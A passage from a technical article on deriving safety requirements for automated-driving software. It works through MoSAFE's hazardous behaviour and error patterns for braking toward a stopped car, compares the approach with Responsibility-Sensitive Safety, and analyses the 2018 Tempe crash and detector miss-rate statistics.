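| S3, life-threatening | 10.3 to 15 | 3.57 to 7.83 | 7.83 |

The final value, 7.83 seconds, is the time the car takes to cover 117.5 metres at 15 m/s without braking. The other values from the formula match the preprint's, except at the boundary between S2 and S3, where the formula gives 3.37 seconds and the preprint gives 3.57. A mistyped digit could explain the difference, but the difference affects a later result in the preprint, which uses 35 steps for this boundary.

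The published value underestimates the severity of some interruptions. An interruption of 3.5 seconds can end in an impact at 10.8 m/s, which falls in S3, but it is listed as S2 at worst in the preprint's table. At 3.57 seconds, the impact speed can reach 11.1 m/s. A developer who copied the table would miss some interruptions that can cause life-threatening injuries. The error does not affect the 1.97-second boundary for a collision of any kind.

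Another assumption in the table offsets this error in many crashes. The severity classes come from accident statistics on belted people in the front seats of the striking car, and they depend on how much that car's speed changes in the collision. Czarnecki and Kuwajima set this change equal to the impact speed, but it is only about half as large if the two cars have the same mass. Even an impact at the full 15 m/s would then change the speed by 7.5 m/s and count as S1. The assumption is nearly correct when the car hits a truck or a bus, so it does not offset the error in those crashes.

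Czarnecki and Kuwajima base their use of crash statistics on the 2018 edition of a guide from SAE, the engineering society. The current edition, *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), covers only collision hazards from systems that control a vehicle's motion. Braking for a stopped car is within that scope. A pedestrian in the lane would require different injury thresholds, but the impact speed would be calculated the same way.

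### Turning durations into patterns

A car may stop braking several times during an approach, not just once as in the analysis so far, and the number, timing and length of the interruptions all affect the result. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give an example with two interruptions, lasting 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. After the first, the car has to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². After the second, it is too close to stop and hits the stationary car at 6 m/s despite braking fully.

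MoSAFE counts only the total interrupted time, because a separate entry for every possible combination of interruptions would make the list of patterns impractically long. The undisturbed approach lasts 15 seconds, or 150 steps of a tenth of a second, and any interruption shortens it, so 150 steps are always enough. The limit of 1.97 seconds contains 19 complete steps, so the car does not hit the stationary car if it fails to brake in fewer than 19 of the 150 steps. Rounding down to 19 steps, or 1.9 seconds, makes the rule slightly cautious.

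The other severity classes have patterns of the same form. A crash of severity S1 or worse requires at least 23 interrupted steps, and one of S2 or worse requires at least 28. For S3, the preprint gives 36 steps, while the recalculated limit gives 34.

These patterns are over-approximations that contain every sequence of interruptions that can cause a crash of the stated severity, along with many that cannot. The pair of interruptions in the example adds up to 40 steps and falls into the S3 pattern, although the impact at 6 m/s is only S1. Not braking for the first 6.8 seconds (68 steps) also falls into the S3 pattern, but the car stops more than a metre short of the stationary car.

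Such errors are on the safe side, because if a developer shows that the whole pattern is rare enough, the dangerous sequences inside it are at least as rare. But the perception software then has to meet a stricter requirement than is necessary for the road situation. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that a pattern that only counts steps cannot be any tighter. A developer who found the requirement too strict would have to include the timing of the interruptions, which would make the pattern harder to work with.

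Counting steps is only valid if scattered interruptions are never worse than a single one of the same total length. Otherwise, some sequence of 18 interrupted steps might cause a crash that the rule excludes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem, stated without proof, that one continuous interruption can always replace several and lead to a higher impact speed. The theorem is plausible because the car loses speed whenever it brakes between two interruptions. The model's equations partly confirm it for two interruptions, since no pair with braking in between can bring the cars into contact in less than 1.97 seconds of total interruption. This check does not cover longer series or every impact speed, so the general claim still needs a proof.

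The model contains only two cars, so "no crash" means only that they do not collide with each other. After a long early interruption, the moving car avoids the stationary one by braking fully from 15 m/s, and hard braking is itself a candidate deviation. An interruption that is harmless in this scenario can therefore be hazardous when another vehicle is close behind, and the developer has to analyse that scenario too.

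### Braking too weakly

Insufficient braking is far less dangerous than an interruption. Czarnecki and Kuwajima model it as a policy that calculates the required braking and then commands only a fraction of it. When braking is reduced by 14 per cent throughout the approach, the car starts braking somewhat late and overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. When it is reduced by 50 per cent, they put the overshoot at less than 2 metres, well within the 5-metre gap.

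The car corrects the error because the policy recalculates the requirement all the time. Any braking that is missing now leaves the car faster and closer, which raises the requirement a moment later. If the missing share is η and the car can still brake at 8 m/s² when the reduced command reaches that level, the overshoot in metres works out as:

112.5 × η × 8^(−1/η)

For a reduction of one half, the result is about 0.9 metres. The cars would touch only if about 74 per cent of the required braking were missing for the entire approach. During an interruption this correction does not work, because the policy's demand never reaches the brakes. This scenario therefore needs a loose limit on errors in the size of the braking command and a tight limit on complete loss of the command.

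The result applies to calculation errors, such as those caused by a speed estimate that is too low. It does not cover worn brakes, because the car may then be unable to reach 8 m/s² when it needs to. The two deviations can also occur together. A car that already brakes too weakly has less distance in reserve, so the engineers have to recalculate the permissible interruption using the weaker braking.

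### Scenarios with and without patterns

Besides the approach to a stationary object, Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled five other scenarios in the same way. Two also concern interrupted braking: a slower vehicle merges in front of the car, or the vehicle ahead brakes hard. Two concern unintended acceleration while the car waits behind a stopped vehicle or follows a moving one. In the last, the car fails to yield at an intersection with stop signs. They report that the method worked in all of them but give full numbers only for the stationary-object scenario.

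Some of these scenarios needed other kinds of pattern. One kind counts only consecutive steps, so scattered lapses do not add up. Another counts consecutive steps at the start of the scenario.

All of these deviations concern speed. Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave lateral behaviour, such as drifting out of the lane or steering late round an obstacle, to future research. This is a considerable gap, because a driving automation system at level 2 or above also steers. A lateral pattern would have to cover the vehicle's position across the road, its heading and neighbouring traffic, and a correction to the left can create a new danger on that side. One continuous deviation may no longer be the worst case. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also expect complex vehicle dynamics, especially in high-performance evasive manoeuvres, to rule out exact formulas and require many simulation runs instead.

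### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a better-known model of safe driving, uses nearly the same mechanics but is meant to turn the legal duty of care into mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS starts from five common-sense rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

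For the first of these rules, RSS defines a safe distance. It assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as can reasonably be expected, and that the car behind accelerates during its response time before it starts to brake. The minimum distance is then

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car has speed v and the front car speed w. The response time is ρ, and a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during that time. After it, the rear car brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at B at most. When the distance falls below d, the rear car must carry out a "proper response", which means braking at b or harder once the response time is over.

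With a stationary car in front, w is zero and the last term disappears. Setting the acceleration to 1 m/s², the braking to 8 m/s² and the response time to τ then gives vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/16, which is the distance MoSAFE's condition requires for avoiding contact. A braking interruption therefore acts like an unusually long response time. RSS calculates the distance a car must keep for a given response time, whereas MoSAFE calculates how long braking can be interrupted without contact, given the distance set by the intended driving policy.

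Because of this, the two models can judge the same behaviour differently. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example parameters of a 0.3-second response time, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car. At 15 m/s, these values give a safe distance of 35 metres to a stationary car. A car that should have started to brake gently at 117.5 metres could drive on for 5.5 seconds before it broke the RSS rule. MoSAFE would count all of that time as a deviation from the intended behaviour. The RSS rule does not identify which departures from proper driving are survivable, so a developer cannot use it to determine how well a detector has to perform.

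RSS relies on assumptions about other drivers because no car can rule out every accident. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if the cars around it steer into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always responds properly never hits the one in front, provided that the front car does not brake harder than assumed or drive backwards. If developers assume that others may brake very hard, they cover more real cases, but the car drives so defensively that it holds up traffic. At the extreme, it would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set these assumed limits.

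The published distances are deliberately conservative. *ScenePilot* (2026), a framework that generates critical test scenarios, replaces them with distances based on the vehicles' physical limits to find situations that are difficult but still solvable. MoSAFE's calculation is closer to ScenePilot's because it lets the car use its full braking power after an interruption.

The proof behind RSS is better established than MoSAFE's theorem about single interruptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal model of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and a proof that cars following the model do not collide in the direction of travel. RSS also defines a safe distance for movement across the road, which MoSAFE does not yet cover. According to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous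 Driving Services* (2026), two vehicles are in a dangerous situation only if they violate both the longitudinal and lateral safe distances at once. Lateral behaviour patterns could start from these definitions.

Developers can also build RSS into the car. In the design Hasuo describes, a complex controller, possibly based on neural networks, does most of the driving. A simple monitor checks the safe distance and, when the car is about to violate it, hands control to a basic controller that carries out the proper response. The safety proof then has to cover only the monitor and the basic controller, not the complex one. But the monitor depends on correct perception. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS cannot guarantee even its first rule if the perception system misses the vehicle ahead.

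### Goal-aware rules

Another limitation of the original RSS rules is that they prevent collisions but do not help the car reach its goal. Suppose a car in the left lane has to make an emergency stop on the hard shoulder. The National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022) shows that a car following only those rules may avoid a collision by braking to keep its distance, but be blocked by other vehicles from changing lanes and never reach the shoulder.

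*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) extends the rules to guarantee both safety and arrival. Engineers divide the manoeuvre into stages, such as moving over one lane, moving over another and stopping at the chosen place. They then work backwards from the last stage, which succeeds only from certain positions and speeds. These become the goal of the stage before it. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes how this leads to a single condition for the whole manoeuvre. If the condition holds at the start, the car can reach the shoulder safely, perhaps by accelerating past another vehicle or by braking to let it go first.

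The extension uses a formal logic whose statements have four parts: a condition at the start, a driving manoeuvre, the result at the end and a safety condition that holds throughout. Proofs for the separate stages can be combined into a proof for the complete manoeuvre. Every type of situation still needs its own rule, and the National Institute of Informatics estimates that a complex rule takes a few weeks to develop with software support. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the work to intersections.

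The rule for pulling over gives a stronger guarantee but also requires stronger assumptions, including that the other vehicles keep a constant speed. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, therefore add a fallback. If another vehicle changes its speed, the car gives up the guarantee of reaching the shoulder and follows the original collision-avoidance rule. They prove what each layer guarantees and under which assumptions.

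Czarnecki and Kuwajima see RSS and its goal-aware version as sources for the intended behaviour, from which an engineer can derive hazardous deviations. They also suggest that the logic of the goal-aware rules could express MoSAFE's models and patterns, and could be a basis for tools that automate the backward reasoning. In MoSAFE, that reasoning continues from the vehicle's behaviour into its software, where a series of missed detections may cause a braking interruption.

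## Hazardous error patterns: which component errors cause those deviations

A detector, a speed estimate or a planner can cause the same two-second braking interruption. Before engineers can set requirements for one of these components, they have to work out which of its outputs would lead to the interruption. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe such outputs with hazardous error patterns, the component-level equivalent of the hazardous behaviour patterns used for the whole vehicle.

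### Errors and sequences of errors

ISO 26262 defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct value". For a perception component, the correct value is the ground truth, meaning what was actually on the road. A detector makes an error if it misses a car, reports one that isn't there or gets the distance wrong.

Prediction and planning have no ground truth. If a car at a junction could turn or drive straight on, a good prediction includes both possibilities and remains correct whichever one the driver picks. Ruling out a plausible turn would be an error. Many plans may be acceptable, so engineers assess a plan's quality or measure how far it departs from a desired policy. In the stopped-car example, the policy is a formula, and any braking command that differs from its result is an error.

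An error sequence is the series of errors that one component makes over successive time steps. The approach to the stopped car lasts up to 150 frames, and in each frame the detector either finds or misses the car. That makes 2^150 possible sequences, too many to examine one by one. A hazardous error pattern is a rule that defines a set of sequences, such as "at least 19 misses in 150 frames". To be useful for safety, the set has to include every sequence that can cause the hazardous behaviour.

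### Hazardous misperception patterns

The idea of hazardous error patterns comes from work on safety cases, which are developers' structured arguments that a system is safe enough. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that safety cases for automated driving made claims about crashes and about the accuracy of neural networks, with hardly anything to connect the two. One template they criticise includes a sample claim about the maximum number of crashes per million miles and another that a detector recognises traffic lights in 87 per cent of images. The template leaves open how many crashes the unrecognised lights would cause.

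A hazardous misperception pattern is a driving scenario paired with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. In the dangerous sequences, the detector misses an approaching vehicle, or misjudges its position or speed, for long enough that the car starts to turn.

Salay and colleagues worked out the pattern for a stopped car, using a lidar detector that runs at ten frames a second and a tracker that loses an object after nine consecutive misses. Their car drives at up to 40 km/h, normally brakes at about 2 m/s² and can brake at no more than 2.86 m/s². This leaves so little braking in reserve that an interruption of 0.48 seconds, which corresponds to five frames, is enough to cause a collision. Adding the nine misses that the tracker bridges gives a pattern of 14 or more misses, not necessarily consecutive.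 The pattern includes some harmless sequences. For example, two separate groups of nine misses add up to 18 but do not interrupt the braking for long enough to cause a collision.

The mechanics behind the 1.97-second limit also give 0.48 seconds for this car, but they place the worst interruption about 15 metres from the stopped car. The published distance of 19.65 metres is how far the moving car has travelled by then.

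More seriously, the figure of 14 applies only if the tracker is already following the stopped car when braking should begin. If the detector has not yet found the car, the tracker has no track to continue through the missed frames. The moving car then continues at the speed limit, and after 12 missed frames even full braking comes too late, so a limit of 14 would not cover this case.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima later extended the idea from perception to every software component and changed the assumption about the start of the scenario.

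### A detailed model with switches

The model that produced the behaviour patterns contains only the driving policy and the motion of the car. To analyse the components, Czarnecki and Kuwajima refine it into a detailed scenario model. They add road conditions that affect the sensor data, namely the stopped car's appearance, the rest of the scenery and fog. They also insert the sensor, detector, tracker and odometry before the driving policy in the vehicle part of the model.

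The model's tracker outputs the true distance unless the detector has found nothing for c consecutive frames. In that case it outputs the maximum detection range, as the detector does when it has no object to report. Frames before the start of the scenario count as misses, so the tracker starts with no earlier detection to carry forward. This cautious assumption covers a late first detection, which the figure of 14 leaves out.

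Engineers first check that the design is safe when no component makes an error. If the detection range exceeds 117.5 metres, the planner receives the true distance and speed from the start, and the car stops where it should. They then add switches at the inputs of the tracker and the planner. A switch can replace a signal with its correct value or inject misses in frames the engineers choose. If every other input to the component is correct, any braking interruption must come from the injected misses.

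### Backwards from the brakes to the detector

The derivation works backward through the data flow, from the braking-interruption pattern (19 or more interrupted steps out of 150) to every planner input that would produce it. In program verification, the complete set of inputs that lead to a given output is called the weakest precondition. Programmers usually look for the inputs that guarantee a correct result, but the same reasoning also finds those that lead to a dangerous one. The set has to be complete because limiting the probability of only some dangerous inputs would leave the others unrestricted.

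When the tracker loses the stopped car, the planner receives the maximum range as the distance. It then calculates braking below 1 m/s² and holds its speed or accelerates, which matches the model's braking interruption. When the distance and speed are correct, the planner brakes as intended. Each frame without a track therefore causes one interrupted step, and nothing else in the model causes one. The tracker's error pattern is thus the same as the braking pattern, with 19 or more frames out of 150 lacking a track.

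This result depends on the assumed detection range. With a range of only 60 metres, the model's planner would treat an empty road like an obstacle 60 metres away and brake at about 2 m/s². Real software may signal an empty road differently, so engineers have to check such details of the model against the code.

The tracker is harder to reverse because the number of missed detections does not determine the number of frames without a track. Suppose c is nine. If the detector finds the stopped car in the first frame and every ninth frame after it, it misses 133 of the 150 frames, but the tracker never drops the car. By contrast, 19 consecutive misses at the start all reach the planner, because the tracker has no track yet to maintain.

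Czarnecki and Kuwajima over-approximate the set of dangerous sequences, since an exact description would have to specify the length and position of every run of misses. Their approach relies on the fact that the tracker can hide misses but never adds any. If the tracker's output lacks the car in 19 or more frames, the detector must have missed the car in at least 19. The set of all sequences with 19 or more misses therefore contains every dangerous one. It includes sequences with as many as 150 misses, because the tracker may have hidden many of them.

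Fewer than 19 missed detections in 150 frames therefore cannot cause this crash. For a crash with life-threatening injuries, the preprint's limit is 35 misses, or 34 with the corrected severity boundary. These limits assume exact distance and speed estimates and immediate reactions. They also rely on the unproved theorem that a single interruption is always the worst case.

Within the model, the limit of 19 is stricter than necessary because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. The tracker lets every miss through only at the start of the approach, when the car can go without braking for almost seven seconds. Later, when two seconds without braking are enough for a collision, the tracker already has a track and hides the first eight misses of every run. With c at nine, a collision therefore takes at least 28 misses, of which the tracker hides eight and 20 interrupt the braking.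 The preprint's formula for the tracker includes one more frame than its text, which would raise the minimum to 29. Czarnecki and Kuwajima do count the hidden frames when they compare the model with real driving software, for which they predict that up to 16 misses are safe and the first collisions occur at 24.

### A fault tree of patterns

Engineers commonly record such a chain of causes in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to the events behind it. In an ordinary fault tree, each node is a single event, such as a broken pump. In MoSAFE, each node is a pattern over the whole approach:

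| Node | Relation to the node above it |
|---|---|
| Braking interrupted in at least 19 of 150 steps | Top event |
| No track in at least 19 of 150 frames | Causes the interruptions |
| One of the detection sequences that make the tracker lose the car this often | Causes the loss of the track |
| Detector misses the car in at least 19 of 150 frames | Always true when the node above occurs, but not necessarily its cause |

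Czarnecki and Kuwajima draw the causal links as single arrows and the link to the last node as a double arrow, for logical implication. Every dangerous sequence contains at least 19 misses, but a sequence with that many can be harmless, like the one with 133 misses. As with the behaviour patterns, a limit on the probability of the whole set of sequences with at least 19 misses also limits the probability of the crash. But a test drive with 19 misses is not a near-crash, and counting such drives as crashes would exaggerate the risk.

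Earlier researchers derived fault trees from program code by weakest-precondition reasoning, with single faults as nodes. Others added gates for the order of events. Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead represent time in the nodes, and they know of no earlier fault trees that do this or that use implication arrows for over-approximations.

### Missed detections and a wrong speed

The car also brakes too weakly if the planner's second input, the speed estimate, is too low. The required braking grows with the square of the speed, so an estimate that is 7 per cent too low reduces the braking by about 14 per cent. Weak braking alone causes a collision only if about 74 per cent of the braking is missing, which would require a speed estimate about 49 per cent too low.

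Czarnecki and Kuwajima divide hazardous braking into three branches: too many misses with an acceptable speed estimate, an unacceptable speed estimate with a safe number of misses, and both errors together. The limit on misses must be recalculated for the worst speed estimate that still counts as acceptable, because the weaker braking that results leaves less spare distance.

Let p be the probability of too many misses and q the probability of an unacceptable speed estimate. If the two are independent, the branches add up to

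p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + pq = p + q − pq

Both probabilities are small, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima drop the product and use p + q. They state that the errors are independent in their system but give no reason.

Snow could affect both. Falling snow can hide the stopped car from a camera or lidar. Snow on the road makes the wheels slip during braking, so they turn too slowly for the vehicle's actual speed and a wheel sensor's reading is too low. Salay and colleagues note that poor visibility from precipitation is probably more common when road friction is low.

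Suppose that 1 per cent of all approaches take place in snow, and that each error occurs only in snow, in a tenth of those approaches and independently of the other. Each error then occurs in one approach in 1,000 overall (p = q = 0.001). An engineer who assumed that the errors were independent across all approaches would expect both in one approach in a million, but they occur together in one in 10,000.

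The sum p + q is still safe to use because it counts approaches with both errors twice, so it can never be too low, however closely the errors are related. Here it gives 0.002, while the true probability of hazardous braking is 0.0019. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's final formula therefore does not need the independence assumption.

If a camera backs up a lidar and the car fails to brake only when both miss the obstacle, multiplying their miss probabilities assumes that the misses are independent and would underestimate the risk a hundredfold in this example. Czarnecki and Kuwajima call for patterns defined over both inputs in such cases. Snow also reduces the available braking, which changes the pattern. If the maximum braking falls from 8 to 4 m/s², the limit drops from 19 missed frames to 17, and p has to be the probability of this stricter pattern.

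### Evidence that persistence matters

Two recent studies examine how the duration of errors matters for other perception systems and controllers.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rated the errors of three perception systems on two public datasets of recorded drives. For a phantom object, their score is the speed the car would lose by braking for it, which is average braking multiplied by duration. For a missed object, it is the hardest braking that would have been necessary in any single frame. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below their thresholds for critical errors, so a plain error count is a poor measure of danger.

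Duration makes a large difference to the phantom scores. A phantom that lasted 24 frames and required braking of only 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s, while one that required 6.4 m/s² but lasted three frames scored 9.5 m/s. In one of the collections, one system had fewer phantom cars than a competitor, but its total score was about 50 per cent higher because its phantoms lasted longer. These scores are weak evidence that persistence is important, however, because the formula multiplies by duration.

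The score for missed objects ignores how long an object is missed. The effect of this could hardly be seen in recorded drives, because the recorded car was not relying on the detector under test. In one drive, the detector missed the vehicle ahead for about 16 seconds while the recorded car slowed and stopped as normal. A car that depended on this detector might have kept going. The scores also include many irrelevant objects. In one of the collections, roughly 90 per cent of the missed cars rated critical were not in the recorded car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend their metrics for finding cases worth a closer look, not for certifying safety.

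In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated how a car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking responds to perception errors. With normal perception, the car followed another on a highway without colliding. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. After the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment of the danger.

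The 0.4 seconds are far below the 1.97 seconds of the stopped-car example, but the simulated emergency system brakes only when a collision is 1.2 seconds away, which leaves little time to make up for a gap. The gentle braking in the stopped-car example begins much earlier and leaves a large reserve. Engineers therefore cannot transfer a limit from one scenario or driving policy to another. Ganiuly and colleagues also do not report how the collision rate changes with the length of the gap, so 0.4 seconds is not a measured safety limit.

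They then tried a rule that permits emergency braking only after an obstacle has been detected in three consecutive frames. The rule reduced unnecessary emergency braking by 63.7 per cent, but the first two detections of a real obstacle can no longer trigger emergency braking. Software with such a rule therefore adds misses of its own, and the limit of 19 assumes a tracker that adds none.

### The Tempe crash

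On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road but was streaming a television show on a phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause and lists failures by Uber as contributing factors. The full report from NTSB also reconstructs what the software did in the last seconds:

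| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
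| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time its classification changed, it discarded the tracking history and treated her as a new object. Without earlier positions, it could not work out that she was moving across the road. When the classification briefly stayed the same, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

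Uber's system tracked the pedestrian until the impact and reported no sensor or system failure, so a count of missed detections would have been close to zero. By the stopped-car pattern, the approach was safe. The tracker model assumes that one detection within the last few frames is enough for a correct output, which was not true in this crash. The assumption is reasonable for a stationary car because the planner needs only its position. For a person crossing the road, the software also needs a direction and a speed, which it can calculate only from several positions of the same object. In Uber's software, the stages after the sensors added errors, so a correctly measured position could still lead to a wrong prediction.

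A suitable pattern would count wrong predictions instead of misses. A prediction is wrong if it places the person outside the car's path when they are about to walk into it. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. At about 20 m/s, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact, which was 3.5 seconds after the first detection. At ten predictions a second, the hazardous pattern would be a wrong prediction in each of the first 35 frames. The record from Tempe matches this pattern.

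An engineer could then trace the error back to the classification. If the software needs the class to stay the same for a certain number of frames to estimate a speed, every sequence in which the class changes more often than that is dangerous. Sequences with a stable but wrong class are also dangerous, and a pattern that covers only reclassification would miss them. In Tempe, for example, the software twice settled briefly on a class and predicted a path along the lane. According to the NTSB, the software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, but it might still have predicted a crossing from the victim's speed if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian.

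Even the correct prediction 1.2 seconds before impact did not make the car brake hard. Uber had programmed the software to delay emergency braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. In the stopped-car example, this delay would use up about half of the permissible interruption. A backward analysis would reach this rule early because the rule is close to the brakes. The rule is also conventional logic, which engineers can read.

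Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, a later version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version differed in several ways, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping the tracking history.

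### When the logic is complex

The planner in the stopped-car example has six cases and the tracker has one rule, yet even that rule led Czarnecki and Kuwajima to use an over-approximation. Production software is far more complicated, and they concede that complex logic may make the derivation intractable.

For the tracker, the exact set is hard to write down but easy to compute. Whether a sequence of detections is dangerous depends on two counters, one for the current run of misses and one for the frames without a track so far. When c is nine, the counters have only 200 relevant combinations. A short program can update them frame by frame and classify any of the 2^150 sequences. If engineers have a statistical model of the detector's errors, the same program can calculate the probability of the exact pattern, so they do not have to use the stricter count.

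This works because the keep-alive rule stores very little state. A Kalman filter stores continuous estimates of position and speed, and a tracker in dense traffic also has to decide which detection belongs to which object. The possible states are then far too many for a program to list. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used for the proof about RSS, handles continuous quantities without listing them. But its user has to supply a formal model of the software, and proving a model safe is a different task from finding all the errors that would make it unsafe. Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave developing tools to find these errors to future work. They want engineers to be able to choose between a simple pattern and a precise one.

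For the tracker, choosing the simple pattern lowers the limit from 28 misses to 19. In a longer chain of components, engineers may have to approximate a pattern that is already an approximation, and each step can make the requirement stricter until no available detector meets it.

For components too complex even for this, Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest injecting error sequences into the real software in simulation and inferring an approximate pattern from the results. This pattern can omit dangerous sequences that the tests did not include, so it does not provide the guarantee that a derived pattern does.

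## How often an AI-based component produces a hazardous error pattern

In the stopped-car example, reasoning backwards from the brakes identifies a hazardous pattern in the detector's output, such as "at least 19 misses in 150 frames". Nobody can list the images that make the neural network produce such a sequence, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima treat the sensor and detector together as a source of random errors and estimate from test data how often the hazardous pattern occurs.

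After training, the network gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. The images vary, however, so the miss rate depends on the mix of driving conditions.

### Rates for groups of conditions

Engineers divide the conditions in the operational design domain into groups, using existing catalogues of vehicle types, road layouts and weather. For each group, they collect recorded approaches to a stopped car, possibly with some synthetic ones, run the detector on them, and count the approaches in which the hazardous pattern occurs. They multiply the probability of the pattern in each group by how often such approaches occur on the road, and add up the results. The total must stay below a limit that follows from the acceptance criterion.

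Here is the calculation with invented figures:

| Conditions | Approaches per 10,000 km | Probability of the pattern per approach | Patterns per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00008 |
| Clear night | 18 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 |
| Fog | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 |

The sum is 0.00226, or one hazardous pattern in about 4.4 million kilometres. Fog accounts for 2 per cent of the approaches and almost 90 per cent of the patterns, so an error in the fog figure would affect the sum far more than an error in the clear-day figure.

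At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested how such conditions affect detectors. For *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, they simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour and ran five object detectors on the images. They required the detectors' average confidence to reach 0.75 before the last point at which the car could stop comfortably, 25.55 metres from the sign on a dry road, and to stay above that level afterwards. Denser fog consistently lowered the confidence of YOLOv8, a widely used detector, whether or not something partly hid the sign. Its output varied most when dense fog coincided with darkness, so separate groups for fog and for night would not be enough. Detection was also worse at longer distances, so misses are more likely early in an approach.

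### Why the average miss rate is not enough

Developers usually report a detector's accuracy as an average over many images. Suppose a detector misses the stopped car in 10 per cent of frames, and the hazardous pattern is 24 or more misses in 56 frames, the limit Czarnecki and Kuwajima found for real driving software.

If each miss is independent of the others, the number of misses in an approach follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5.6, and the probability of 24 or more is about 1.7 in 10 billion. Suppose instead that the detector never detects the car in one approach in ten and always detects it in the other nine. The average miss rate is still 10 per cent, but the probability of the hazardous pattern is 1 in 10, almost 600 million times higher.

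The first estimate is also badly wrong when approaches differ much less. If the detector misses 30 per cent of frames in one tenth of the approaches and about 7.8 per cent in the rest, the average is again 10 per cent. Even if misses are independent within each approach, the pattern then occurs in about one approach in 360.

A real detector's misses are probably partly correlated from frame to frame. Successive frames show the same car against nearly the same background, so whatever caused one miss is often still present in the next frame. The 16-second miss that Kaul and colleagues found in a recorded drive would be practically impossible if misses were independent, even at a much higher miss rate.

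To find out which case applies, engineers need consecutive frames from complete approaches so they can count the misses in each one. If misses are independent, nearly all approaches will have between one and a dozen, whereas if they are clustered, every approach will have either none or 56. Engineers can also measure the probability that the frame after a miss is another miss, which is 10 per cent if misses are independent and 100 per cent if they are clustered. They cannot get either measure from shuffled or unrelated images.

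Engineers would easily distinguish these two extremes with a hundred recorded approaches. Rare clusters are much harder to find. A complete failure in one approach in 10,000 hardly changes the detector's average miss rate, but engineers would need to record about 30,000 approaches for a 95 per cent chance of capturing at least one such failure.

### From a permitted failure rate to a permitted miss rate

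*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does the calculation in the other direction, from a limit on system failures to a limit on a neural network's misses. The example is a system that warns pilots taxiing towards a closed area of an airport. A neural network detects no-entry signs in camera images, and conventional logic confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of 12 images.

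The aircraft's safety assessment leaves a limit of 2 unconfirmed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. Seven or more misses in the 12 images prevent a confirmation. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the probability of this failure is the sum of

C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The sum reaches the limit when p is about 12.4 per cent. Pai sets the requirement at 10 per cent to leave a margin. The formula then gives about 5 failures in 100,000 operations.

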